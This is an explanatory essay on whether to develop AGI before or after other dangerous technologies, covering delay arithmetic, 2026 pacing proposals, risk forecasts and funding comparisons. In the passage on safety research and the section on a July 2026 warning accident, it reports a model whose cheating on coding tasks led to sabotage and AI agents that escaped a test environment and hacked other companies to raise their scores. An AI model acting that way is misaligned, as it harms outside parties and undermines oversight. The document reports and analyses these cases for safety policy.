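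A step risk comes from going through a transition and ends when the transition does. Bostrom compares it to crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast does not halve the danger. He thinks creating superintelligence may be a step risk, at least if it happens quickly, because the outcome would depend much more on preparation than on whether the change took milliseconds or hours.

In 2014 Bostrom judged that state risks were low enough for a ten-year delay to add very little danger, while ten more years of preparation could help a great deal. The state risk from engineered viruses has probably grown since then, as AI models have become better at explaining biology. But AI causes some of that growth, so slowing AI would also slow the growth in risk.

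*Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes from an online reading group on the book, includes an unusual argument that Bostrom's estimate was too low. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars, yet nobody has seen signs of a civilisation that has spread across space. Some step between a lifeless planet and such a civilisation must therefore be extremely hard. If that step lies ahead of us, something usually stops civilisations like ours. The notes summarise Kenzi Amodei's argument that this is unlikely to be a superintelligence that colonises space, because astronomers would notice that too. The dangers that come before AI would then deserve more weight. However, this is a weak reason to hurry, because the hard step may lie in the past, perhaps at the origin of life, and an AI could destroy its makers without leaving their planet.

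### The case for AGI first

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) argued that developers can give AI a conscience, unlike nanotechnology, biotechnology or nuclear technology. He called an AI "Friendly" if it benefits people and does not harm them. A Friendly AI working on nanotechnology could design defences against dangerous machines and refuse to design weapons, whereas a molecular factory would make whatever its owner asked for.

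Yudkowsky argued that safe AI would reduce the risk from nanotechnology more than safe nanotechnology would reduce the risk from AI. He concluded that Friendly AI was "the best challenge to confront first". He also believed that AI was safer than nanotechnology in itself, but said this was beside the point.

Bostrom made the same argument in his 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* and again in the 2014 book. If nanotechnology comes first, people face its dangers and then those of superintelligence, whereas they face only the dangers of superintelligence if that comes first. So there could be a case for hastening superintelligence even if it were the riskiest technology.

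Nanotechnology could even make the later danger from AI worse. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Nick Bostrom* (2015), Bostrom lists better computer hardware, which would speed up AI, among the existential risks from nanotechnology. The asymmetry is less clear for other technologies. Biotechnology, for example, might produce more capable safety researchers, which could reduce the risk from AI.

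Yudkowsky also doubted that waiting would help. He argued that better computers reduce the skill needed to build an AI but not the skill needed to make it safe, so a delay would let less capable teams build one. He expected the safety work to take less than a tenth of the programming effort in an AI project. He has since become far more pessimistic about that work, and in 2023 he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to the largest training runs. The asymmetry between AI and nanotechnology could still hold, but it's a poor reason to hurry if nobody knows how to make the AI safe.

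### An example with two risks

Suppose, with invented numbers, that creating AGI carries a 10% risk of existential catastrophe, that developing molecular manufacturing carries a 5% risk, and that a successful AGI would remove the risk from molecular manufacturing. If AGI comes first, humanity has a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe. If molecular manufacturing comes first, humanity has to survive both transitions, and the chance is 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%.

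The extra time before AGI could reverse this result. It would be better to develop molecular manufacturing first if researchers used that time to cut the AGI risk below about 5.3%, roughly half its level without a delay. In general, if *a* is the AGI risk without a delay and *m* is the risk from molecular manufacturing, the delay has to bring the AGI risk below (*a* − *m*)/(1 − *m*). The table shows how the result changes under different assumptions, including when AGI doesn't completely remove the danger from molecular manufacturing.

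| AGI risk without delay | Molecular manufacturing risk | Share of that risk a successful AGI removes | Chance of avoiding catastrophe with AGI first | Molecular manufacturing first is better if delay cuts AGI risk below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | All | 90% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 5% | Half | 87.8% | 7.6% |
| 10% | 5% | None | 85.5% | 10% |
| 10% | 1% | All | 90% | 9.1% |
| 10% | 10% | All | 90% | No reduction is enough |
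| 50% | 5% | All | 50% | 47.4% |

The result depends mainly on how much safer AGI becomes with time. If waiting doesn't make AGI safer, developing it first is at least as good in every row. If AGI is very dangerous, even a modest improvement in safety justifies waiting. In the last row, the risk only has to fall from 50% to about 47%. Bostrom likewise thought delay would be most attractive if superintelligence were much riskier than the other technologies. He gave strong reasons to expect its risk to fall over several decades, since research on controlling AI had barely begun.

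It is also unclear how much of the danger from the other technologies AGI would remove. Bostrom expected superintelligence to end wars and technology races, at least where it formed a "singleton", a single decision-maker able to settle such conflicts for the whole world. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that would act as an operating system for the Solar System and block anyone who tried to hurt someone else. But if several companies and countries were competing, a safe AGI in one of them wouldn't stop another from building molecular weapons. AGI might even bring those weapons sooner, if the argument from generality is right. A singleton could prevent this, but it would have enough power to impose a permanent tyranny if its goals or its owners were bad.

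### The cost of waiting

The choice between these two orders is now rather artificial. Molecular manufacturing researchers are still placing single pairs of atoms, so waiting for the technology could delay AGI for decades. A more realistic question is whether to build AGI as soon as possible or a few years later.

Suppose the world faces a 0.1% state risk of existential catastrophe each year until a successful AGI ends that risk. A ten-year delay then lowers the chance of survival by about one percentage point, and it is worth accepting if it cuts the AGI risk from 10% to below about 9.1%. If the state risk is 1% a year, the delay has to cut the AGI risk to below 0.5%, which is much harder to believe. As a rough rule, another year of waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the AGI risk by more than the state risk for that year.

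In these sums, a catastrophe is equally bad whenever it happens, and benefits to people alive today get no extra weight. Bostrom calls this the impersonal perspective. He contrasts it with a person-affecting perspective, which considers only people who already exist or will exist whatever we choose. That perspective gives much more reason to hurry, because nearly everyone alive today will die within a century unless medicine improves enormously.

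About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.7% of the population. If AGI would quickly end most of these deaths, someone who cared only about the survival of present people would accept a year's delay only if it lowered the risk from AGI by at least another 0.7 percentage points. But drug trials are slow, which is a reason to doubt that AGI would save so many people so soon. *Superintelligence 27* adds that if another technology seemed likely to greatly extend present people's lives, they would have more to lose from a catastrophe and should become more cautious again.

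### Enhancement or emulation first

More intelligent people might handle AGI better, but they would probably also build it sooner. Bostrom notes that if something sped up everything, including safety research, the outcome would be the same but arrive earlier. Enhancing intelligence therefore helps only if it speeds up safety research more than it speeds up AI development.

Bostrom thought that enhancing human intelligence before building AGI would help people control it. He expected controlling superintelligence to depend on foresight and theory, where intelligence counts most, while building AI would involve more trial and error. Enhanced people might also recognise the danger earlier. Other problems need time more than intelligence. If a future weapon gave every later war a one in ten chance of ending civilisation, countries might need decades to learn to live in peace before it existed,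 and cleverer scientists would only build it sooner.

Safety research has turned out to be more experimental than Bostrom expected. For example, researchers trained a model and found, by watching what it did, that cheating on programming tasks could lead to sabotage. If safety research continues to depend on experiments, delay will be most useful after a powerful model exists for researchers to study but before anyone relies on it. This dependence on experiments also weakens the case for enhancement, which would be slow anyway if it relied on genetic selection.

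Whole brain emulation might be a safer first form of machine intelligence. Bostrom considers three possible advantages: researchers understand human abilities better than those of an unfamiliar AI, an emulation might keep human motives, and the transition to machine intelligence might be slower. He is not confident about any of them. A person copied into software and given enormous power might behave badly, and nobody knows how an emulation would respond to attempts to improve it.

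Emulation would also be followed by a second transition, because AI would eventually become more powerful than emulated brains. By the earlier arithmetic, if emulation carried a 5% risk, it would have to cut the later AGI risk from 10% to below 5.3% to be worth doing first. It might do this in favourable conditions. Bostrom imagines cautious emulations running 100,000 times as fast as people, with a six-month lead over their competitors, which would give them 50,000 years of thinking time to work out how to make AI safe.

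The most serious objection is that work on emulation may produce AI instead. Bostrom calls this a technology coupling, meaning that developing one technology tends to lead to another. Researchers who learn how parts of the brain work could copy those parts into an AI without reproducing any person's motives, and Bostrom thinks such an AI would probably be more dangerous than one designed from scratch. In the 2015 conversation, he said mapping the connections of the human brain might speed up AI but was fairly unlikely to lead to emulation.

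AI has recently helped brain mapping more than the reverse. Anyone who wants brain emulation to come before AGI would therefore have to speed up brain research without the AI that now does much of it, or use that AI while preventing it from becoming an AGI.

### Defensive technologies first

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a version of differential development in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He wants to speed up technologies that protect people without giving anyone much power over others, such as vaccines, indoor air cleaning and software that is harder to hack. Those who argue for AGI first would instead protect people by creating something more powerful than every threat.

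Buterin's approach helps whichever technology arrives first, and people can pursue it without knowing the order or whether molecular manufacturing will work. Suppose better defences cut the risk from molecular manufacturing from 5% to 2%, and the risk from AGI from 10% to 8% by making it harder for an AGI to attack people. The chance of avoiding catastrophe then rises from 90% to 92% if AGI comes first, and from 85.5% to about 90% if molecular manufacturing does.

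However, some protective technologies are also dangerous. Bostrom notes that surveillance and lie detection could stop terrorists and help countries verify agreements, but could also help a dictator stay in power permanently. Slowing AI could also slow protective technologies, since AI already helps to design proteins and detect new viruses. Narrow systems do much of this work, so developers could keep improving them during a slowdown if the rules distinguished them from AGI.

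In January 2025 Buterin also proposed giving governments the means to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two in an emergency, if defences were not ready. This would avoid a problem with pauses that stop training but let chipmaking continue. Unused computing power, which Bostrom calls a "hardware overhang", would build up during such a pause, and AI might advance too suddenly for people to respond when the pause ended.

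### Whether anyone can choose the order

No government or company controls all the technologies. Yudkowsky warned in 2001 that if countries outlawed AI research, a fringe group or rogue state that cared less about safety would be more likely to lead it. His warning was more convincing when he expected that a small, talented team could build AGI. Leading models now need huge numbers of advanced chips, which only a few companies make, so governments have more ways to enforce a limit. Their control would weaken if better software let developers train dangerous models on ordinary computers.

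Competition makes restraint difficult even when everyone sees the danger. Bostrom describes a simple model in which each team's speed depends on its ability minus how much its safety precautions slow it down. If all the teams are equally able, the one with the fewest precautions wins, so they all end up taking none. In the model, the danger falls when some teams are much more able than others and when each has a stake in the others' success. It rises with the number of teams, and it also rises when teams know one another's abilities, because those in a close race take more risks.

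That last result is a problem for anyone who wants companies to be open about their progress. But the model assumes that the teams have no agreement, and an agreement to slow down is hard to enforce unless outsiders can see what each team is doing. Openness is therefore more likely to help if it comes with binding limits.

Another difficulty is that people may prepare for a technology only after they see it coming. Bostrom finds in Drexler's writings on nanotechnology an argument for starting dangerous research early. If society prepares only once a large project is under way, an early start gives more time to prepare, because the project will take longer to finish. A related argument is that small disasters are welcome because they may prompt precautions against large ones. Bostrom endorses neither argument, and both depend on guesses about how the public will react.

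Something like a warning accident occurred in July 2026. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI paused training. Its head, Sam Altman, had been a leading advocate of faster AI, but he said companies might have to pace its development so that society had time "to harden" around its new capabilities. This is an argument for putting defences first.

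### The proposals of 2026

A week after OpenAI disclosed the escape, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories included senior executives. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the letter said that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

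The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter's signatories asked for the ability to slow AI development, not for a pause. They wanted this ability in place before AI automated its own development. That is easier to agree on than when to use it, and The Decoder found that the signatories disagreed among themselves.

State lawmakers behind three AI safety laws went further in a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September. They asked the companies to agree on a common pace until progress on safety had clearly overtaken progress on capability. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* describes an earlier open letter that called for a ban on superintelligence until it had strong public support and there was broad scientific consensus that it would be safe. That letter had more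 than 50,000 signatures by October 2025. The ban would put safety research first whatever harm the delay caused, so it makes most sense to people who think the AGI risk is high and the state risk is low.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. His November plan would instead slow AI development through legislation, with risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies and a speed limit on AI that improves AI. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that the law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model could help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

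The 90-day wait would come when safety researchers could learn most from it, after a new model exists and before that model speeds up work on its successor. It would also add little risk, about 0.025% if the state risk is 0.1% a year. But the case for delay in Bostrom's book assumed several decades of safety research, and 90 days may be too short to solve a serious problem that the tests uncover. Much would depend on whether a company that found such a problem had to keep waiting.

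On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. Companies would need safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could loosen as confidence in safety grew and as people's own capabilities grew (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). This proposal comes closer than the others to putting human enhancement first. Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control something far beyond their understanding even if its goals were perfectly aligned with theirs.

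Such limits need a measure, and Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Jakub Pachocki had suggested perplexity a week earlier. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Companies could compare models on the same text, but a model's ability to act also depends on later training and on the software around it. For example, GPT-6 Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 with different software, though its perplexity would have been the same.

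The developers' support for slowing down has not persuaded everyone. *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* (White) found mixed reactions among policymakers to Amodei's first call in September. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic for the November plan. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called that plan "regulatory capture", which means regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control.

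The suspicion has some basis, because a large company can pay for evaluators and withstand delays more easily than a small one, and a limit on everyone could preserve the leader's advantage. But making companies wait before they use their strongest models to help build successors would slow the leader most, since it has the strongest models. Sacks's charge also concerns who gains from the plan, and a rule can reduce risk even if it benefits the company that proposed it.

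In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf shares the suspicion but draws a different conclusion. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, and argues that the industry should not police itself. He also rejects the idea that AI's future is inevitable, because regulation changes which uses of a technology make money. That answers the futility objection well within one country but applies less to rivals abroad. According to Parekh's *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026), Amodei and NVIDIA's Jensen Huang have disagreed all year about China and open-source AI. A speed limit on American companies alone might delay the first AGI, or might mainly change who builds it.

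## How to divide effort among the technologies

A government that puts its political effort into slowing AI has less left for vaccines or DNA screening. Donors and people choosing careers face a similar tradeoff. The best way to divide effort depends partly on how large each risk is, which forecasters have tried to estimate several times since 2008. Their estimates differ enormously, partly because they come from different people and concern different outcomes.

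### Estimates from 2008 to 2022

*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom 2008) collected the best guesses of people attending a conference on catastrophic risk in Oxford. The median estimate of the chance that molecular nanotechnology weapons would cause human extinction by 2100 was 5%, the same as for superintelligent AI. Participants thought nanotechnology weapons were more likely than AI to cause smaller disasters, giving them a 25% chance of killing at least a million people, compared with 10% for AI, and a 10% chance of killing at least a billion, compared with 5%. They seem to have thought that an AI disaster would quite often kill everyone.

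This was an informal poll of people already worried enough about catastrophes to attend a conference on them. Sandberg and Bostrom also left out blank answers, which would make the medians too high if some people meant a blank as zero.

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in ten from AI with the wrong goals, one in thirty from engineered pandemics and one in a thousand from nuclear war. Molecular manufacturing no longer had its own figure. Ord warned that each number could easily be three times too high or too low.

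*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2023) describes a much larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, for which the institute recruited 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), one of the organisers explains the tournament's four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally read what other teams had predicted. They could revise their forecasts at each stage.

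The institute feared that discussing deadly pathogens would spread dangerous ideas, so it asked about extinction from pathogens in a separate survey with no debate. Bridget Williams, who wrote up the biology results with the institute, notes that only seven biology experts completed the final version.

| Source | Outcome | AI | Biology | Nuclear war | Molecular nanotechnology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
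| Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) | Extinction by 2100 | 5% | 2.05% | 1% | 5% for weapons, 0.5% for accidents |
| Ord (2020) | Existential catastrophe within a century | 10% | 3.3% | 0.1% | No separate figure |
| Tournament experts, each in their own field (2022) | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 1.01% | 0.5% | Not asked |
| Tournament superforecasters (2022) | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.012% | 0.07% | Not asked |

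AI ranks above biology in every row, but the ratio ranges from about 2.4 in the Oxford survey to about 32 among the superforecasters. Someone who trusts the superforecasters should worry much less about AI than Ord does, and even less about biology. The ranking also depends on whether the outcome is extinction or mass death. The superforecasters thought AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction, but they gave nuclear war a 4% chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity, and AI only about 2%.

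### Why experts and superforecasters disagree

The experts' estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters' estimate. Both groups put the risk from natural events such as asteroid impacts at about 0.004%, so the experts were not more pessimistic about every risk. Forecasters can use the long record of past impacts to estimate the risk from asteroids, but they have no comparable record for AGI.

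Recruitment probably explains some of the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute found many of its experts through organisations that work on existential risk. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that gives such risks high priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) suggests how much estimates depend on who gives them. People who came to a Harvard event on the subject put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI at 50.5% on average. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5%.

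Estimates also depend on how the question is worded. When the institute asked members of the public for odds, such as one in a thousand, instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower. The effect may be much smaller for experts and superforecasters, who are more used to thinking about small probabilities. But even a tenfold effect would be larger than the gap between the two groups' estimates for AI.

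Four months of discussion hardly changed anyone's mind. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people look for evidence that confirms their views when no result will embarrass them for decades. The institute then brought together 22 people with sharply opposed views, who spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. The worried group put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. They expected even the most informative question they could settle by 2030 to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

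Despite these differences, both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, and the worried group gave 40%. Much of the disagreement was therefore about timing. A sceptic could put biosecurity first for the next few decades while expecting AI to become the larger danger later.

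Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* checked the 38 questions that had been settled and found experts and superforecasters about equally accurate overall. Experts did better on AI, giving an average probability of 24.6% to what happened on four tests of AI progress, compared with 9.7% for superforecasters. But people who were accurate on the short-term questions were no more or less worried about the long-term risks, so the results give little reason to prefer either group's estimate of extinction risk.

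### The forecasts of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys a panel of AI experts. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports their estimates of the chance that, by 2100, an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median estimate is 2%. If AI by then matches or surpasses the best people at both intellectual and physical work, the median estimate is 10%, compared with 15% for a catastrophe of that size from any cause.

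Another 2026 panel disagrees less with the Forecasting Research Institute's panel than their headline numbers suggest. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) reports that 272 experts recruited by researchers at MIT judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to become catastrophic within five years. Their definition of a catastrophe included losses of more than $100 billion and very large-scale damage to privacy or democracy, so a single cyberattack on banks could qualify without killing anyone. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about smaller disasters, and its median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would kill 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage in one event by 2050.

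*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that nobody has a track record of predicting AGI, however much they know about AI. It cites a 2025 survey that asked experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance and another quarter gave 30%. If experts disagree this much about mathematics, a forecast of extinction by 2100 should have wide margins of error.

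### The largest risk and the next dollar

Knowing the exact size of each risk would not settle how to divide effort, because money may remove much more of one risk than of another. If $100 million removes a thousandth of a 10% risk of catastrophe, that risk falls by 0.01 percentage points. If the same sum removes a fiftieth of a 1% risk, that risk falls by 0.02 points. The money is then better spent on the smaller risk.

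If AI is *r* times as risky as biology, the next dollar is better spent on biosecurity when it would remove a fraction of the biological risk more than *r* times as large as the fraction of AI risk it would remove. On Ord's figures, *r* is about 3, and it is easy to imagine a cheap measure such as DNA screening exceeding that ratio. On the superforecasters' figures, *r* is about 32.

Extra money usually removes a smaller fraction of the risk as a field grows, because funders support the best projects first. A simple assumption is that every doubling of a field's budget removes the same fraction of the risk. An extra $100 million is more than half a doubling for a field that already has $200 million, but only about a twentieth of a doubling for one that has $3 billion. It therefore removes about 12 times as large a fraction of the risk in the smaller field.

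People choosing a career can't move their skills between fields as easily as donors can move money. A 30-year-old virologist who takes five years to retrain in AI safety gives up a seventh of a 35-year career. If she then does half as much good work each year as she would have done in virology, AI work has to be about 2.3 times as valuable as the same amount of virology to justify the move. A student with no speciality gives up much less, and so has more reason to choose a field by the size of the risk and the shortage of people working on it.

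### What governments and donors spend

Published budgets show only roughly which fields are short of money, because they cover different periods and AI companies do not publish full accounts of their safety spending.

| Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million a year (2025) | Testing AI models and research on safety |
| The Alignment Project, led by the same institute | £27 million in total (by February 2026) | Grants for research on keeping AI under control |
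| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Up to $10 million (2026) | Evaluating AI models and developing standards |
| Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving | About $40 million (2025 call for proposals) | Technical research on AI safety |
| US health department's three main biodefence programmes | About $2.8 billion (2025) | Developing, buying and storing vaccines and drugs |
| US National Nanotechnology Initiative | $2.2 billion (requested for 2025) | Nanotechnology research in general |

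The four AI safety items, which are public and charitable funding, come to less than $200 million, about a fifteenth of the biodefence figure. By comparison, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned in early 2026 to invest about $650 billion that year, mostly in data centres.

The comparison with biodefence exaggerates AI safety's shortage of funding. Biodefence programmes spend heavily on stockpiles for known threats such as anthrax and smallpox, which would do little against a new engineered virus. Their budgets can also fall quickly. In August 2025 the US health department ended 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, although such vaccines are among the fastest to design for a new disease. A donor who wants to prevent the worst pandemics may find that defence against new pathogens is also short of money.

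The nanotechnology figure is even harder to compare, because most of the money goes to better materials, electronics and medicines, not to protection against assemblers. The figure therefore doesn't show that governments are prepared for molecular weapons. But while researchers can place only a few atoms at a time, a protective programme would have little to do beyond watching for signs of faster progress.

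New donors can change these proportions quickly. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, committed $25 billion to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. It did not say how it would divide the money or how soon it would spend it. Even a twentieth of that sum, if spent on AI safety, would be several times the AI safety total in the table, and additional money from anyone else would then do less.

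### Risks that need two technologies

All these comparisons assume that each catastrophe would be caused by one technology, but some could require two. Suppose the risk of catastrophe would be 1% from biology without AI, 4% from AI without modern biology, and 9% with both. The separate risks add up to only 5 percentage points. The other 4 come from combining the technologies, for example when people use AI to design a virus.

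In 1953 the economist Lloyd Shapley devised a way to divide a joint result among its contributors. Each contributor's share is the average of what it adds across every order in which the contributors could join. Biology adds 1 point if it comes first and 5 if it comes after AI, so its share is 3. AI adds 4 points if it comes first and 8 if it comes after biology, so its share is 6. The shares add up to the joint total of 9.

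| Way of counting | AI | Biology | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each technology without the other | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Shapley value | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Risk removed by making only that technology safe | 8 | 5 | 13 |

The Shapley value divides blame fairly, but it is a poor guide to action. Making AI completely safe would remove 8 points of danger, not the 6 in its Shapley value, because it would also remove the combined danger. Making biology safe would remove 5 points for the same reason. An AI safety charity and a biosecurity charity could therefore truthfully claim possible benefits of 8 and 5 points, which add up to 13, although there are only 9 points to remove.

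AI is four times as risky as biology by the first method, twice as risky by the second and 1.6 times as risky by the third. The order of two technologies is the same under every method, because each method adds the same amount to both, but the order of three can change. Suppose biology alone adds 3 points of risk, AI alone adds 2, robotics alone adds none, and AI combined with robotics adds another 4. Biology is the most dangerous on its own, but making it safe would remove only 3 points, while making AI safe would remove 6 and making robotics safe would remove 4.

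Survey estimates can be hard to compare because experts may count a catastrophe involving both AI and another technology under either one. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated that its experts attributed a median of about 30% of all catastrophic risk to AI if AI progress is slow and 67% if it is rapid. Experts who gave AI a large share argued that it was becoming involved in every route to catastrophe, while those who gave it a small share treated the other dangers as separate. The two groups may have disagreed only about how to count the risks, not about what could happen. Similarly, Williams suggests that the biology experts in the 2022 tournament may have given high estimates partly because they imagined an AI releasing a pathogen.

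The value of work on one technology also depends on how well work on the other goes. In the two-technology example, making biology safe is worth 5 points if AI remains dangerous but only 1 point if AI is already safe. Comparing particular measures therefore makes more sense than comparing whole technologies. A screening rule that stopped a quarter of the combined danger would remove 1 point, as much as eliminating all the risk from biology alone, and that reduction could not be credited entirely to either field.

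### AGI first, biosecurity first or both

People who would put AGI first can cite the small budgets and the risk estimates, nearly all of which rank it highest for extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) takes this position and proposes a worldwide halt. It cites Yoshua Bengio's estimate of a 20% chance of catastrophe and Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance that something goes very badly wrong on the scale of civilisation. It also cites a 2023 statement, signed by hundreds of prominent people, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war. That wording supports giving AI as much attention as those risks, but not putting it first.

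The proposed agreement would have to include every relevant company and government. If it left out one leading developer, it might achieve little, so money spent on it could have almost no effect until the last holdout joined. The rule about doublings does not fit such a project. Technical research on AI safety and better testing of models are less ambitious, but they can help a little even if most of the world ignores them.

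The case for putting biosecurity first is that a severe pandemic could come at any time, including before AGI. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100, and 2050 as the likely year if so. According to Williams, teams in the 2022 tournament often started from a historical rate of 0.3% to 0.35% a year for a disease that kills more than 1% of humanity, which implies a chance of more than 20% by 2100. Most then lowered the figure because medicine has improved. Better vaccines and cleaner air would also save lives in ordinary epidemics, whatever happens with AI.

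But preparation for AGI also has to start before it arrives. The same experts put the chance of AGI by 2039 at one in four, assuming it comes this century, and research on controlling it may not be finished by then. The argument from timing is much stronger for measures that work quickly, such as closing gaps in DNA screening, than for a 20-year programme, which competes with AI safety research over the same period.

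A mixed portfolio avoids betting everything on one set of estimates. Under the rule about doublings, the world should divide its total spending roughly in proportion to the risks. On Ord's figures, AI would get 75% of the money and biology 25%, if those were the only two risks. On the superforecasters' figures, AI would get 97%. On the figures from the Oxford survey of 2008, molecular nanotechnology would have got about 44%, AI 40% and biology 16%. Nobody can yet build the machines that the nanotechnology money would have protected against, so a funder should keep some money back and change the proportions as evidence arrives.

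These percentages apply to everyone's spending together. A donor who wants a 75:25 split between AI safety and biosecurity should give to whichever field is furthest below its share, rather than split each gift 75:25. With biodefence at $2.8 billion, AI safety would need about $8.4 billion to reach its share, far more than the published total. On these numbers, a general donor should favour AI safety for now, though one who knows of an unusually effective biosecurity project could reasonably fund that instead.

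### The Federation of American Scientists

The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank founded in 1945 by scientists who had built the atomic bomb, questions the need to choose between the technologies. It held six roundtables with experts on nuclear, biological, cyber and military risks and on AGI. Its final report, *Converging Risks* (2026), concludes that AI "interacts with existing risks rather than replacing them". Its shorter account, *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026), by a writer with a background in nuclear non-proliferation, describes AI as changing the speed, scale and complexity of existing dangers.

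The Federation of American Scientists treats risk as threat × vulnerability × consequence. For a biological attack, these would be the people who want to make a weapon, the gaps in DNA screening that would let them do so, and the resulting deaths. AI can increase all three. If it raised each by half, the risk would be about 3.4 times as large, so a technology that only makes existing dangers somewhat worse could still matter a great deal. The Federation uses the formula to find places to intervene, not as a precise model.

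This approach works well for the combined part of the risk, where neither AI specialists nor biologists can see the whole problem. It fits the argument from agency less well, because if an AI system with its own goals escaped human control, there would be no older risk for it to multiply. The Federation accepts that weak oversight could turn AI itself into a threat. Its funder, the Future of Life Institute, organised the 2025 open letter for a ban on superintelligence, but the report does not adopt that position and is meant to be useful also to people who think AI is an ordinary technology.

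Nanotechnology has largely dropped out of the discussion. In the Oxford survey, molecular nanotechnology weapons tied with AI as the greatest threat of extinction. Eighteen years later, the Federation of American Scientists' *AI x Global Risk Nexus Project* lists nuclear and biological weapons, cyber warfare and lethal autonomous weapons among its subjects, but none of its reports is about nanotechnology.

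Participants in the project's AGI roundtable favoured "no-regrets" measures, which would be worth taking whenever AGI arrives. *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) lists several, including government teams that can test AI models independently, exercises that rehearse a loss of control, and a channel for companies to report incidents. People who put AGI first and people who put biosecurity first could support most of them. But these measures still use money and staff, and the list does not show whether a health agency with one vacancy should hire a virologist or someone who can test AI models.
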